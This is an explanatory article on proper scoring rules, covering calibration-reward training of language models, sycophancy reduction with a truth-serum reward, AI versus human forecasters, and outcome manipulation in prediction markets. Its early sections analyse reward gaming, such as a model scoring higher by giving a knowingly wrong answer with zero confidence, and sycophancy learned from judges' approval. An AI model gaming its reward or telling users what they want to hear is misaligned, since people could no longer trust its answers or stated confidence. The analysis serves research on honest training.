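| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus log loss | Minus squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (knowingly wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

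When the reward is the log score plus a bonus for correctness, a model that can't decide between two cities earns about −0.19 on average by naming one of them with 50% confidence. It would earn 0 by naming a third city that it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Giving a knowingly wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus shrinks the problem but can't remove it, because the expected log loss still outweighs the expected bonus when an answer's chance of being right is small enough.

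Rewarding calibration alone is worse, because a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence then scores as well as a correct answer given with full confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier training methods had this weakness. Their own formula narrowly avoids it. If a correct answer were worth half a point instead of one, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct would score −0.04 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

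They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The main training set had 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often couldn't know the answer. The table also shows results on six other sets of questions, from trivia to school maths. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence.

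| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, exactly what it would have if it claimed certainty every time. The combined reward almost eliminated the error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems, the combined reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy barely changed (72.7% against 72.9%).

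Prompting improved calibration much less than training on the combined reward did. Telling the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure reduced its calibration error on the main questions from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar gains by a different method in *ConfTuner*. Before a model states its confidence, it assigns a probability to every figure from 0 to 100, and they applied the Brier score to all these probabilities together. Averaged over five sets of questions, a Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11, but a Qwen model's fell only from 0.38 to 0.29.

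Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, rewarded a model for listing three answers, each with its own confidence, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. On a set of medical cases, this model found 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 for a model trained to give one answer at a time and asked three times. But the three-answer model's first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

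### Five scoring rules and one model

The questions in these experiments already had answers. Turtel and colleagues applied proper scores to forecasts of news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion weights, on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965. Each question came with summaries of news articles published before the forecast date. (Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software built the questions, so they have a commercial interest in the method.)

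They trained five copies of the model, each with a different strictly proper score. Two of these were the log and Brier scores. The third, the spherical score, divides the probability *p* given to what happened by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The other two come from a family of scores that lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

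| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Average length of response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. With the Brier reward, the score fell by 0.021 (95% range 0.012 to 0.031). Because 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The untrained model scored 9% better than that, and the best trained model scored 19% better.

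Turtel and colleagues estimated that, for every reward, the models improved more by removing systematic error than by either using relevant information better or giving steadier forecasts. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained one. Only 27% of the training events had happened, so the models may partly have learned that the answer to this kind of question is usually no. That would help less on a set of questions where half the answers were yes.

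### How the training step works

Training favours whichever of the model's eight attempts at a question score above the group's average. The usual version of this method, called group relative policy optimization, also divides each attempt's distance from that average by the spread of scores in the group. Turtel and colleagues left out this division because it can undo the properties of a proper score. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and the model makes two attempts, saying 5% and 15%. The 15% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.18 if the event happens and worse by 0.02 if it doesn't. On average it is better by 0.04, so training moves the model up towards the true 30%. Dividing by the spread removes the difference in size between the 0.18 and the 0.02, so all that matters is which forecast scores better more often. The 5% forecast does so seven times in ten, so training now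 pushes the model down towards 0%, as the linear score would. A developer who uses the Brier score with the usual version of the method could therefore end up rewarding false certainty.

Even without that mistake, rules with the same ideal forecast can produce different forecasters. All five give the best expected score for reporting the true chance, but they penalize errors differently. Suppose an event happens after one attempt gave it 2% and another gave it 10%. The difference between their Brier scores is about twice as large as the difference between attempts of 50% and 58%. With the log score, it is 11 times as large. Training with the log score therefore gives much more weight to rare events. This matters because training was too short for the model to reach the ideal forecast on every question. It lasted only 200 steps and used at most 6,400 questions, so the rule determined which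 errors the model corrected first.

The ranking of the five rules is less certain than their common effect. Turtel and colleagues trained only one model with each rule. When they repeated the log and Brier versions three times, the log version had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, reversing the original order. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs with the same rule. In the repeated runs, the log-trained models still gave steadier and less biased forecasts, while the Brier-trained models made better use of the information in the articles.

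The amount the models wrote also differed by a factor of more than seven, so they did not all use the same amount of computing. The tests used past events, and Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of AI forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that such tests can overstate a model's accuracy if the evidence includes later information or if its training text included the outcome. Turtel and colleagues addressed the first problem by giving their models only articles from before the forecast date. All the models also started from the same weights, so knowledge they already had is unlikely to explain the difference that training made.

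### Whether a calibrated model is an honest one

Li and colleagues write that their score gives a model an incentive to report "its true probability of being correct", meaning how often it is right on questions of that kind. A report is honest only if it matches what the model believes, which may differ from that rate.

A human forecaster scored with a proper rule reports her belief because she understands that doing so gives her the best expected score. Training a language model involves no such reasoning, and instead adjusts whatever produced the model's stated probabilities until they fit the outcomes. Suppose that something inside a model works as an estimate of 90%, and that events with this estimate happen 70% of the time. Training might lower the estimate to 70%, in which case the model has learned something and its report is sincere. Or it might leave the estimate at 90% and teach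 the model to say "70%" whenever it has that estimate, which would earn the same score.

A comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that calibration reveals little about sincerity. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to read the answers of the correctness-only model and estimate the chance that each was right. On the main set of questions, its calibration error was 0.07, not far from the 0.03 of the model that rated its own answers, even though the second model can't have been reporting the first one's beliefs.

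They also asked each model the same question several times and added up its confidence in answers that couldn't all be true. For the model trained on the combined reward, the total was close to 100% on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions it was often higher, but not as high as for the model rewarded only for correctness. A model that is 70% sure of each of two incompatible answers has no single coherent belief to report, so it is hard to say what an honest figure would be.

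A reasonable reply is that a language model may have no belief apart from the estimate that produces its words. In that case, training that changes the stated number also changes the belief, and a calibrated model is as honest as it can be. This can be partly tested. If a trained model gives a probability of 70% but its decisions, such as whether to order a medical test, fit a probability of 90%, then the training has changed only its words. Researchers have already compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions without scoring-rule training, and they could do the same before and after such training. None of the experiments described here did so.

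The studies also gave the models no reason to mislead, since a question about a ceasefire doesn't reward a model for pleasing the person who asks it. In the MASK benchmark, where the prompts did apply pressure, more capable models had more accurate beliefs but still made false statements. Scoring-rule training clearly removes one cause of bluffing, which is a reward that treats confident and cautious guesses the same.

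### Rewards when no outcome arrives

The outcome of a forecast about the year 2100 will come too late to use in training, and many requests for advice never have a checkable outcome. In these cases, developers reward a model according to the opinion of a judge, who may be a person or another model. The mathematics of the combined reward still applies, but *p* becomes the chance that the judge will approve.

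Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 90% chance of being true, but the judge shares a popular misconception and has an 80% chance of marking B as correct and A as wrong. The highest expected reward is 0.2², or 0.04, for answering A and 0.8², or 0.64, for answering B. Training therefore favours answering B with 80% confidence, which is a perfectly calibrated forecast of the judge's verdict but not of the truth.

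A common result is sycophancy, in which a model gives the answer the user seems to want. Human judges often prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, so models rewarded by human judgement tend to learn to be agreeable.

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person in a group answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the group's answers to its typical predicted share, so people earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

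This works because a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Suppose everyone knows that either 10% or 30% of people hold some unpopular view, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who holds the view treats her own opinion as evidence for the higher figure, so she expects 25% of people to share it. Those who don't hold it expect about 19%. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her view is. If the others answer honestly, she expects to earn 0.12 by stating her real view and to lose 0.07 by siding with the majority, even though she knows that most people disagree with her. A reward for agreeing with the group would instead have encouraged her to side with the majority.

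In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) turned this payment into a training reward. They used 1,000 true-or-false questions and put a user's opinion before each one during training. A small open model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each question 64 times and predicted what share of people would say "true". The reward used these 64 responses as the group and never involved the correct answer.

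When the user voiced an opinion, the model changed its answer on 23% of the test questions before training and on 4% afterwards. Its accuracy on questions where the user voiced an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also tried other rewards.

| Reward | Change in answers that flipped, in percentage points | Change in accuracy under pressure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | −19 | +13 |
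| Its payment for answers only | +24 | −29 |
| Its payment for predictions only | −14 | +11 |
| A simpler serum that asks for no predictions | −15 | +14 |
| A version with a stronger proof for small groups | +11 | −13 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

The truth serum did about as well as rewarding correct answers, which is impressive for a method that doesn't use them. But the results fit the theory badly. The version with the stronger guarantee of honesty made sycophancy worse. The reward for predictions reduced sycophancy even though it doesn't depend on the answer, and Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis can't explain this reduction. They suspect that the benefit comes from rewarding rarer answers more, and that it has little to do with the proof that honesty earns the highest reward. Each figure also comes from a single training run and 100 test questions.

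The effect was also much weaker in other models. With the same prompt, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models changed their answers slightly more often after training than before. A Phi-3 model improved by 9 points, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to pick a version by hand. They did this because the version their usual rule selected had begun to give the same answer with or without the user's opinion. A model that always does this gets a perfect flip rate, whether or not it believes its answers.

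In principle, the truth serum comes closer to rewarding honesty than a proper score does, since it is meant to draw out what the model believes rather than what is true. This is a weakness in forecasting, because a model that is sincerely wrong about the year 2100 is rewarded for reporting its mistaken belief. The serum also can't detect a group that consistently reports the opposite of what it believes, because that group gets the same scores as an honest one. Where correct answers exist, training on them is more efficient. Training on examples with the right answers reduced flips to 1% with roughly an eightieth of the computing.

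### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. The most recent comparison comes from Metaculus, which sets teams of AI systems, or bots, against ten of its professional forecasters every season. In the summer of 2026 the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), since the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* gives a 95% range for the spring result that runs from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots.

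Only the best bots are this good. The summer team consisted of the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 would have lost by 12 points. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals took the first four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Results from an open contest are consistent with this. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that view a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), when bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first.

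A second comparison is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on the same kinds of question. In July 2026 it announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an obvious interest in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark relied on human forecasts from 2024. It added that language models had not been as good as superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admitted that its sample was small. It also said that the Metaculus professionals had always won "by a large margin", but that was no longer true by the spring.

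Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that, allowing for the number of attempts, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price. The superforecasters' median forecast and one AI system, Cassi, came closest. Two forecasters can therefore score similarly on these questions because neither improves much on the price they were both given.

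An AI forecast can contain information that the market price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its system was less accurate than the market on a set of heavily traded questions, but that combining the system's forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. Statistical corrections applied after the model had answered improved the system's calibration. Because leading systems combine such corrections with web searches and repeated forecasts, their results don't show how much training on a proper score contributes.

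## Bettors who change the result they bet on

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster has no influence over the event. A forecaster who has influence can also win by making the prediction come true. A stake may still make them work hard, but they may work on changing the result instead of improving the forecast.

Outcome manipulation means changing an event, its measurement or the record of it. A footballer who bets against his own team and then plays badly changes the event. Someone who warms a thermometer changes the reading that decides who gets paid. People also use the word "manipulation" for acts that don't change the outcome. A trader can buy enough contracts to raise a candidate's price on a prediction market, perhaps to make the candidate look popular, without changing any votes. An employee can use secret information to bet on an announcement that her company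 has not yet made, without changing the announcement.

### When interference pays

Interference is profitable on average if

payoff × added probability > cost

The payoff is the difference between what the bettor receives by winning and by losing. The cost includes the expected penalty for getting caught.

A bettor can win far more than the amount risked. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous trader made a profit of $21,398 by betting $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 18°C on 15 April 2026. The following arithmetic uses the size of that bet and is not evidence of what the trader did.

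Including the original $119, winning was worth $21,517 more than losing. A bettor who couldn't influence the result would break even with about a 0.55% chance of winning. For a bettor who could, each percentage point added to that chance would be worth $215. Interference that cost $500 would pay off if it added more than 2.3 points. If it also carried a one in ten chance of a $50,000 fine, it would have to add about 26 points.

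Doubling a bet doubles what a bettor can gain by interfering with the result, but usually makes interfering little harder or riskier. Raising stakes to improve forecasts can therefore create a problem, because a payment large enough to make research worthwhile may also make interference worthwhile. Small stakes are safer, since hardly anybody would tamper with an airport thermometer to win a dollar.

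Forecasters paid by a proper score have a similar incentive to change the result. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and receives $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. She expects $79 if she forecasts honestly. If she can make the event certain and then forecast 100%, she gets $100. She also gets $100 if she prevents the event and forecasts 0%. She therefore has a reason to remove uncertainty in whichever direction is easier, while a bettor gains only if the outcome they bet on happens.

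### A thermometer in Paris and a reporter in Israel

Polymarket reportedly settled its bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Euronews (2026), the reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026 and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different temperatures. One user who had bet on a reading above 21°C made almost €30,000. The reading spiked again on 15 April, the day of the $119 bet, though Euronews dates this spike to 19 April. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the second spike and the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size.

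The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and complained to the airport police of tampering with its data system. In a statement quoted by Newswav, it cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. Internet users suggested somebody had used a hairdryer, but nobody has verified this.

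The wager was on the day's highest temperature, so a false reading lasting a few minutes could decide the bet. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, which still leaves the result dependent on one instrument. Using the middle reading from three stations would be safer, because someone would have to tamper with at least two.

The previous month, gamblers had tried to change a news report. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh on 10 March. According to *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026), people had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile did not count as a strike. Those who had bet "No" therefore wanted him to write that only fragments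 had fallen.

The bettors began with polite emails asking for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged reply in which Fabian appeared to agree, and another journalist's acquaintance offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent messages that described Fabian's family. He said Fabian would make the bettors lose $900,000 and threatened to spend at least that much on ruining him. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026).

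If $900,000 really depended on the result, even a 5% chance of changing it by getting the article rewritten was worth $45,000. Fabian refused and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Neither this investigation nor the one in Paris appears to have led to a publicly reported arrest or charge.

### Moving the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds

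Both of those cases rest on a few incidents, but Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract has thousands of recorded results. The contract pays $1 on "up" if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as at the start, and $1 on "down" otherwise. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined whether traders moved Bitcoin's price to win these bets.

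Until August 2026, Polymarket settled the contract on a single price taken at the close. Chainlink, a data service that combines prices from many exchanges, supplied that price. Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and a trader holds "up" contracts. She can buy a large amount of Bitcoin on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Her order raises the price there, and traders who profit from price differences quickly raise it elsewhere. If the combined price reaches the starting level at the close, her contracts pay. The price may fall back seconds later and leave her with a small loss on the Bitcoin she bought.

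This can be profitable even though Binance is a much larger market. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance. But half of all periods ended with Bitcoin within about 0.07% of its starting price, so a small push could be enough to change the result. Suppose the trader bought 10,000 "up" contracts at five cents each, and a push raises their chance of paying from 1% to 34%. Their expected payout rises from $100 to $3,400. If buying and reselling $1 million of Bitcoin costs her 0.05%, or $500, her expected profit is $2,400 after subtracting that and the $500 she paid for the contracts.

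After the five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between purchases and sales on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period was about 50% larger than in the months before any such contracts existed. The increase was 3.9 times as large in periods when traders still put the chance of "up" between 40% and 60%, when pushing the price was most likely to change the result. In these periods, about a quarter of Bitcoin's price movement in the last ten seconds reversed within the next ten seconds. Real news about Bitcoin's value would have had a more lasting effect.

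Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of periods with the largest late imbalance relative to earlier trading in the same period, without using the contract's price or result. By 8 April, there were 1,613 of these periods. In 304 of them, the late trading went against a side that Polymarket traders had given at least a 90% chance, and that side lost 34% of the time. In normal periods, such strong favourites lost only 1% of the time.

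This comparison shows that large late trades changed who won, but it doesn't show why people made them. Any big sale can push Bitcoin below the starting price, even if the seller doesn't know about Polymarket. In the same group of near-certain contests, another 300 bursts of late trading went in the favourite's direction, where a manipulator had almost nothing to gain. If many of the bursts were ordinary trades, one would expect an even split like this.

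Hedging is another innocent explanation for the late Bitcoin trades, but it fits the evidence poorly, especially when one side is almost certain to win. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts will lose money if Bitcoin rises, and can buy Bitcoin to offset that risk. When the result is almost certain, a small movement in Bitcoin barely changes the contract's value, so the dealer has little to hedge. Late trades still overturned a third of these contests. Dealers' contract positions also built up steadily over the five minutes, whereas the Bitcoin trading came in a burst at the end. Hedging is harder to rule out in close contests, where a tiny movement can decide the whole payout and a dealer may suddenly need to hedge.

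### Who gained and who lost

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profits of each of the 243,155 wallets (accounts identified by a code instead of a name) that traded the contract. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the selected periods and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. The 821 wallets that qualified gained $8.2 million in the selected periods and roughly broke even in other periods. Dealers lost $0.6 million in the selected periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

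The label is based on profit, not observed intent. The Binance data don't identify traders, so nobody has shown that the owners of these wallets placed the late Bitcoin orders. The wallets were also chosen because they made money in certain periods, so the group is certain to show a profit in those periods. Among so many wallets, some will qualify by luck, and lucky traders, like manipulators, would be expected to do worse in other periods. The $8.2 million is therefore better evidence of how much money changed hands than of how many people manipulated the price.

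Dai and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which manipulation hurts ordinary bettors even if they never trade with a manipulator. Dealers on the Bitcoin exchange know that a purchase just before the close may be an attempt to move the price rather than a response to good news, so they raise the price less. Genuine purchases therefore also raise the price less, which hurts ordinary holders of "up" contracts. In one example, a bettor still pays 50 cents for a contract, but its chance of paying out falls from 50% to 47%.

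### Settling on an average

Polymarket changed its settlement rule after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study. It began using an average price on 7 August 2026, and from 14 August it settled the five-minute contract on the average over 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much, so to have the same effect as before, a trader has to push the price six times as far or hold it up for the whole minute.

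The table covers the 79 days before the change and the first 79 days of the 60-second rule. It shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a large burst of late trading in its favour.

| Chance that traders gave the favourite | Before: late trading against favourite | Before: normal periods | After: late trading against favourite | After: normal periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
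| 60% to 70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70% to 80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80% to 90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90% or more | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

(Dai and colleagues measured the favourite's chance ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.)

Late trading no longer helped the less likely side. It is unclear why that side did even worse than normal in the closest contests. An average would reduce the effect of any large late trade, including an innocent one, so the table alone doesn't prove that people manipulated the price.

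The trading is better evidence of intent. After Polymarket changed its rule, the late imbalance on Binance fell from 30% above its original level to 13% above it, and it was no longer concentrated in close contests. People trading Bitcoin for other purposes would have had no reason to stop when the rule changed. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their orders across the whole minute.

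They repeated their profit test on the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in periods with large late imbalances. After the change, the same wallets made $8,000 in such periods, and only 323 of them were still trading. Some of this fall would be expected in any group chosen for its past winnings. To separate luck from manipulation, researchers could choose wallets by their profits in one month under the old rule and check their profits in the next.

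Longer contracts also seem safer. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule, but it increased the late imbalance by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Bitcoin has more time to move well away from its starting price over fifteen minutes, so the same push is less likely to decide the result.

An exchange could instead limit how many contracts one person may hold. This would reduce the payoff from interference, but it would also reduce the reward for research.

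### When voters decide what happened

Many events don't have a number that an exchange can average, so somebody has to read the rules, look at the evidence and declare a result. Kalshi's staff do this, so customers have to trust the company. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone who puts down a deposit can propose a result. If someone disputes the proposal, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote on it.

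*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trader could exploit such a vote. Once the true result is clear, contracts on the losing side are almost worthless. Suppose a trader buys a million of them at one cent each, for $10,000, and then gains control of the vote. If the voters declare the wrong side the winner, the contracts pay $1 million. This would be unprofitable only if the voters responsible lost at least $990,000.

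UMA doesn't guarantee a penalty of that size. A corrupt vote might reduce the value of the voters' tokens, but that loss isn't tied to what they could gain from a particular market. Liu and colleagues give the example of a market with about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. The vote made "Yes" the final result, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. This shows that traders could not rely on public evidence to settle the bet, though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

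As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose that voters put down deposits at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. Anyone could pay to appeal to a more trusted group of reviewers, who could confiscate the deposits of people who voted wrongly. Voters would also need payment for checking the evidence. In a simulation based on past Polymarket disputes, this payment was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets that met the deposit requirement, under the researchers' middle estimate of the cost of checking. The system would still depend on the reviewers, and someone might bribe or threaten them too.

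### Why correcting the price doesn't correct the result

Defenders of prediction markets often reply that manipulators fail because other traders bet against them. The evidence they cite comes from attempts to manipulate prices. In laboratory markets, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found that other traders allowed for a manipulator's orders, so the market remained accurate. Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

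A larger experiment found more lasting effects. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets on Manifold, a site where traders could donate their winnings to charity. They placed bets in randomly chosen markets to move the price up or down by five percentage points, and left the rest alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but a difference was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or if people could compare the price with another site's. A follow-up in markets that used a currency convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results.

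The effects of attempts to move prices therefore often fade, though not always completely. But other traders can expect to profit from correcting the price only if the manipulator can't control the result. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening and someone pushes the price from 40 to 60 cents. Anyone who sells at 60 cents expects to gain 20 cents per contract, so other traders have a reason to push the price back down. If the manipulator has also arranged for the event to happen, those sellers will lose 40 cents per contract. A trader who finds out about the plan can make money by buying too, which pushes the price up further.

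The final price may then be very accurate. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyse a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, each have some private evidence and then vote on the result. A contract pays the average of their votes, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The contract's price starts at 0.5, and before the vote Alice can change it, then Bob can. In one version, each earns the amount by which they reduced the price's squared error.

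Alice's best plan is often to raise the price to 0.75 and vote "yes". If Bob then raises it to 1 and also votes "yes", he earns 0.0625 and she earns 0.1875. He could earn the same by lowering the price to 0.5 and voting "no", so 0.75 is the highest price at which she can still expect him to cooperate. If she raised it to 0.8, he would earn 0.04 by joining her and 0.09 by opposing her.

When they cooperate, the final price and the result are both 1, so the forecast is perfect. But Bob ignored his own evidence when he voted, and the price shows little about what either of them knew. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's evidence favours "yes". If he has more than about a 5% chance of trading, she does best by planning for cooperation. If he is less likely to trade, she expects him to vote according to his evidence, and she sets the price at her real estimate of the result.

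This game is a worst case because each player controls half of the result. One voter in a national election has almost no influence, but a member of a small committee or project team may have nearly as much as a player in the model. Chakraborty and Das give the example of a congressional staff member, who may know more than the public about an important vote and can also affect it.

### Paying for predictions without rewarding sabotage

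A company that wants its employees to predict whether a product will launch on time faces this problem. Suppose an employee thinks the chance is 30%, and the company pays her $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. If she forecasts 30%, she expects to earn $79, but she could earn $100 by making sure the launch is late and forecasting 0%.

The company can remove this incentive with an extra $100 for a successful launch, whatever she forecast. If she believes the chance of success is *q* and reports it honestly, her expected payment becomes

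100 − 100*q*(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 100 + 100*q*²

This rises with *q*, so she gains from anything that makes success more likely. At 30%, she expects $109, and sabotage would reduce that to $100. A $50 bonus would be too small, because an employee who thought success less than 50% likely would still expect to earn more by ensuring failure. She still does best by reporting her true belief, since her forecast doesn't affect the bonus.

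Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules never reward an action that harms the principal, the person or organisation paying for the forecast. They call these rules "principal-aligned". They also proved that, in the worst case, the cost of such rules relative to an ordinary method grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

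For example, if 50 employees could each sabotage the product launch, each would need the $100 bonus, and a successful launch would cost the company $5,000 in bonuses alone. An ordinary market based on the same score pays traders only for improving on the previous price. If the price started at 50%, that market would cost the company at most $25, however many people traded.

The bonus can also make forecasts less honest, because a risk-averse employee may understate the chance of success to insure against missing the bonus. The company would then have less reason to worry about sabotage, but its forecast would be too pessimistic.

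Public betting exchanges can't easily copy this solution, because for every contract that pays if an event happens, someone on the opposite side gains if it doesn't. An exchange can refuse to offer bets on events that people could easily cause, or bar people who have influence over the event, but it can't make every trader want the same result.

### What the rules require

US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This makes the exchange responsible for choosing contracts and settlement methods that are hard to exploit, instead of relying only on punishment afterwards. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, reaffirmed in 2026 that the rule applies to contracts on events. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise the concern the rule is meant to address.

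Recent prosecutions have mostly concerned betting with secret information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, with using classified information about the raid to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Department of Justice alleges that he made more than $400,000 from his bets, and he has pleaded not guilty. The CFTC also filed its first insider-trading charges involving event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid he took part in* (2026). In May, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using confidential company data to bet on what people were searching for. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that he did not enter a plea at his first court appearance.

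Insider trading can make a market more accurate, because the insider moves the price towards what will happen. But the other traders lose money, and the bets may reveal a military or commercial secret. People with inside information also often have some control over the event. A soldier who bets on a raid he will take part in has a financial interest in its success and perhaps its timing, whether or not he acts on it.

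Kalshi addresses both problems by excluding people closely connected to an event. It bars paid campaign staff from its election markets and checks traders' names against campaign payrolls, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). It has also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. The company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it opened more than that in the first three months of 2026. Name checks can't catch a candidate who asks a friend to place the bet, and they don't help when any passer-by might be able to reach the thermometer.

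US rules also don't cover every market. In May 2026, federal and state officials were fighting in court over who should police the exchanges, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). The Paris weather bet took place on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange, which people in the United States could reach only with software that disguised their location. French police are investigating the sensor incident as tampering with a data system, which is an offence whether or not anyone had placed a bet.

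## Forecasts that change the event they predict

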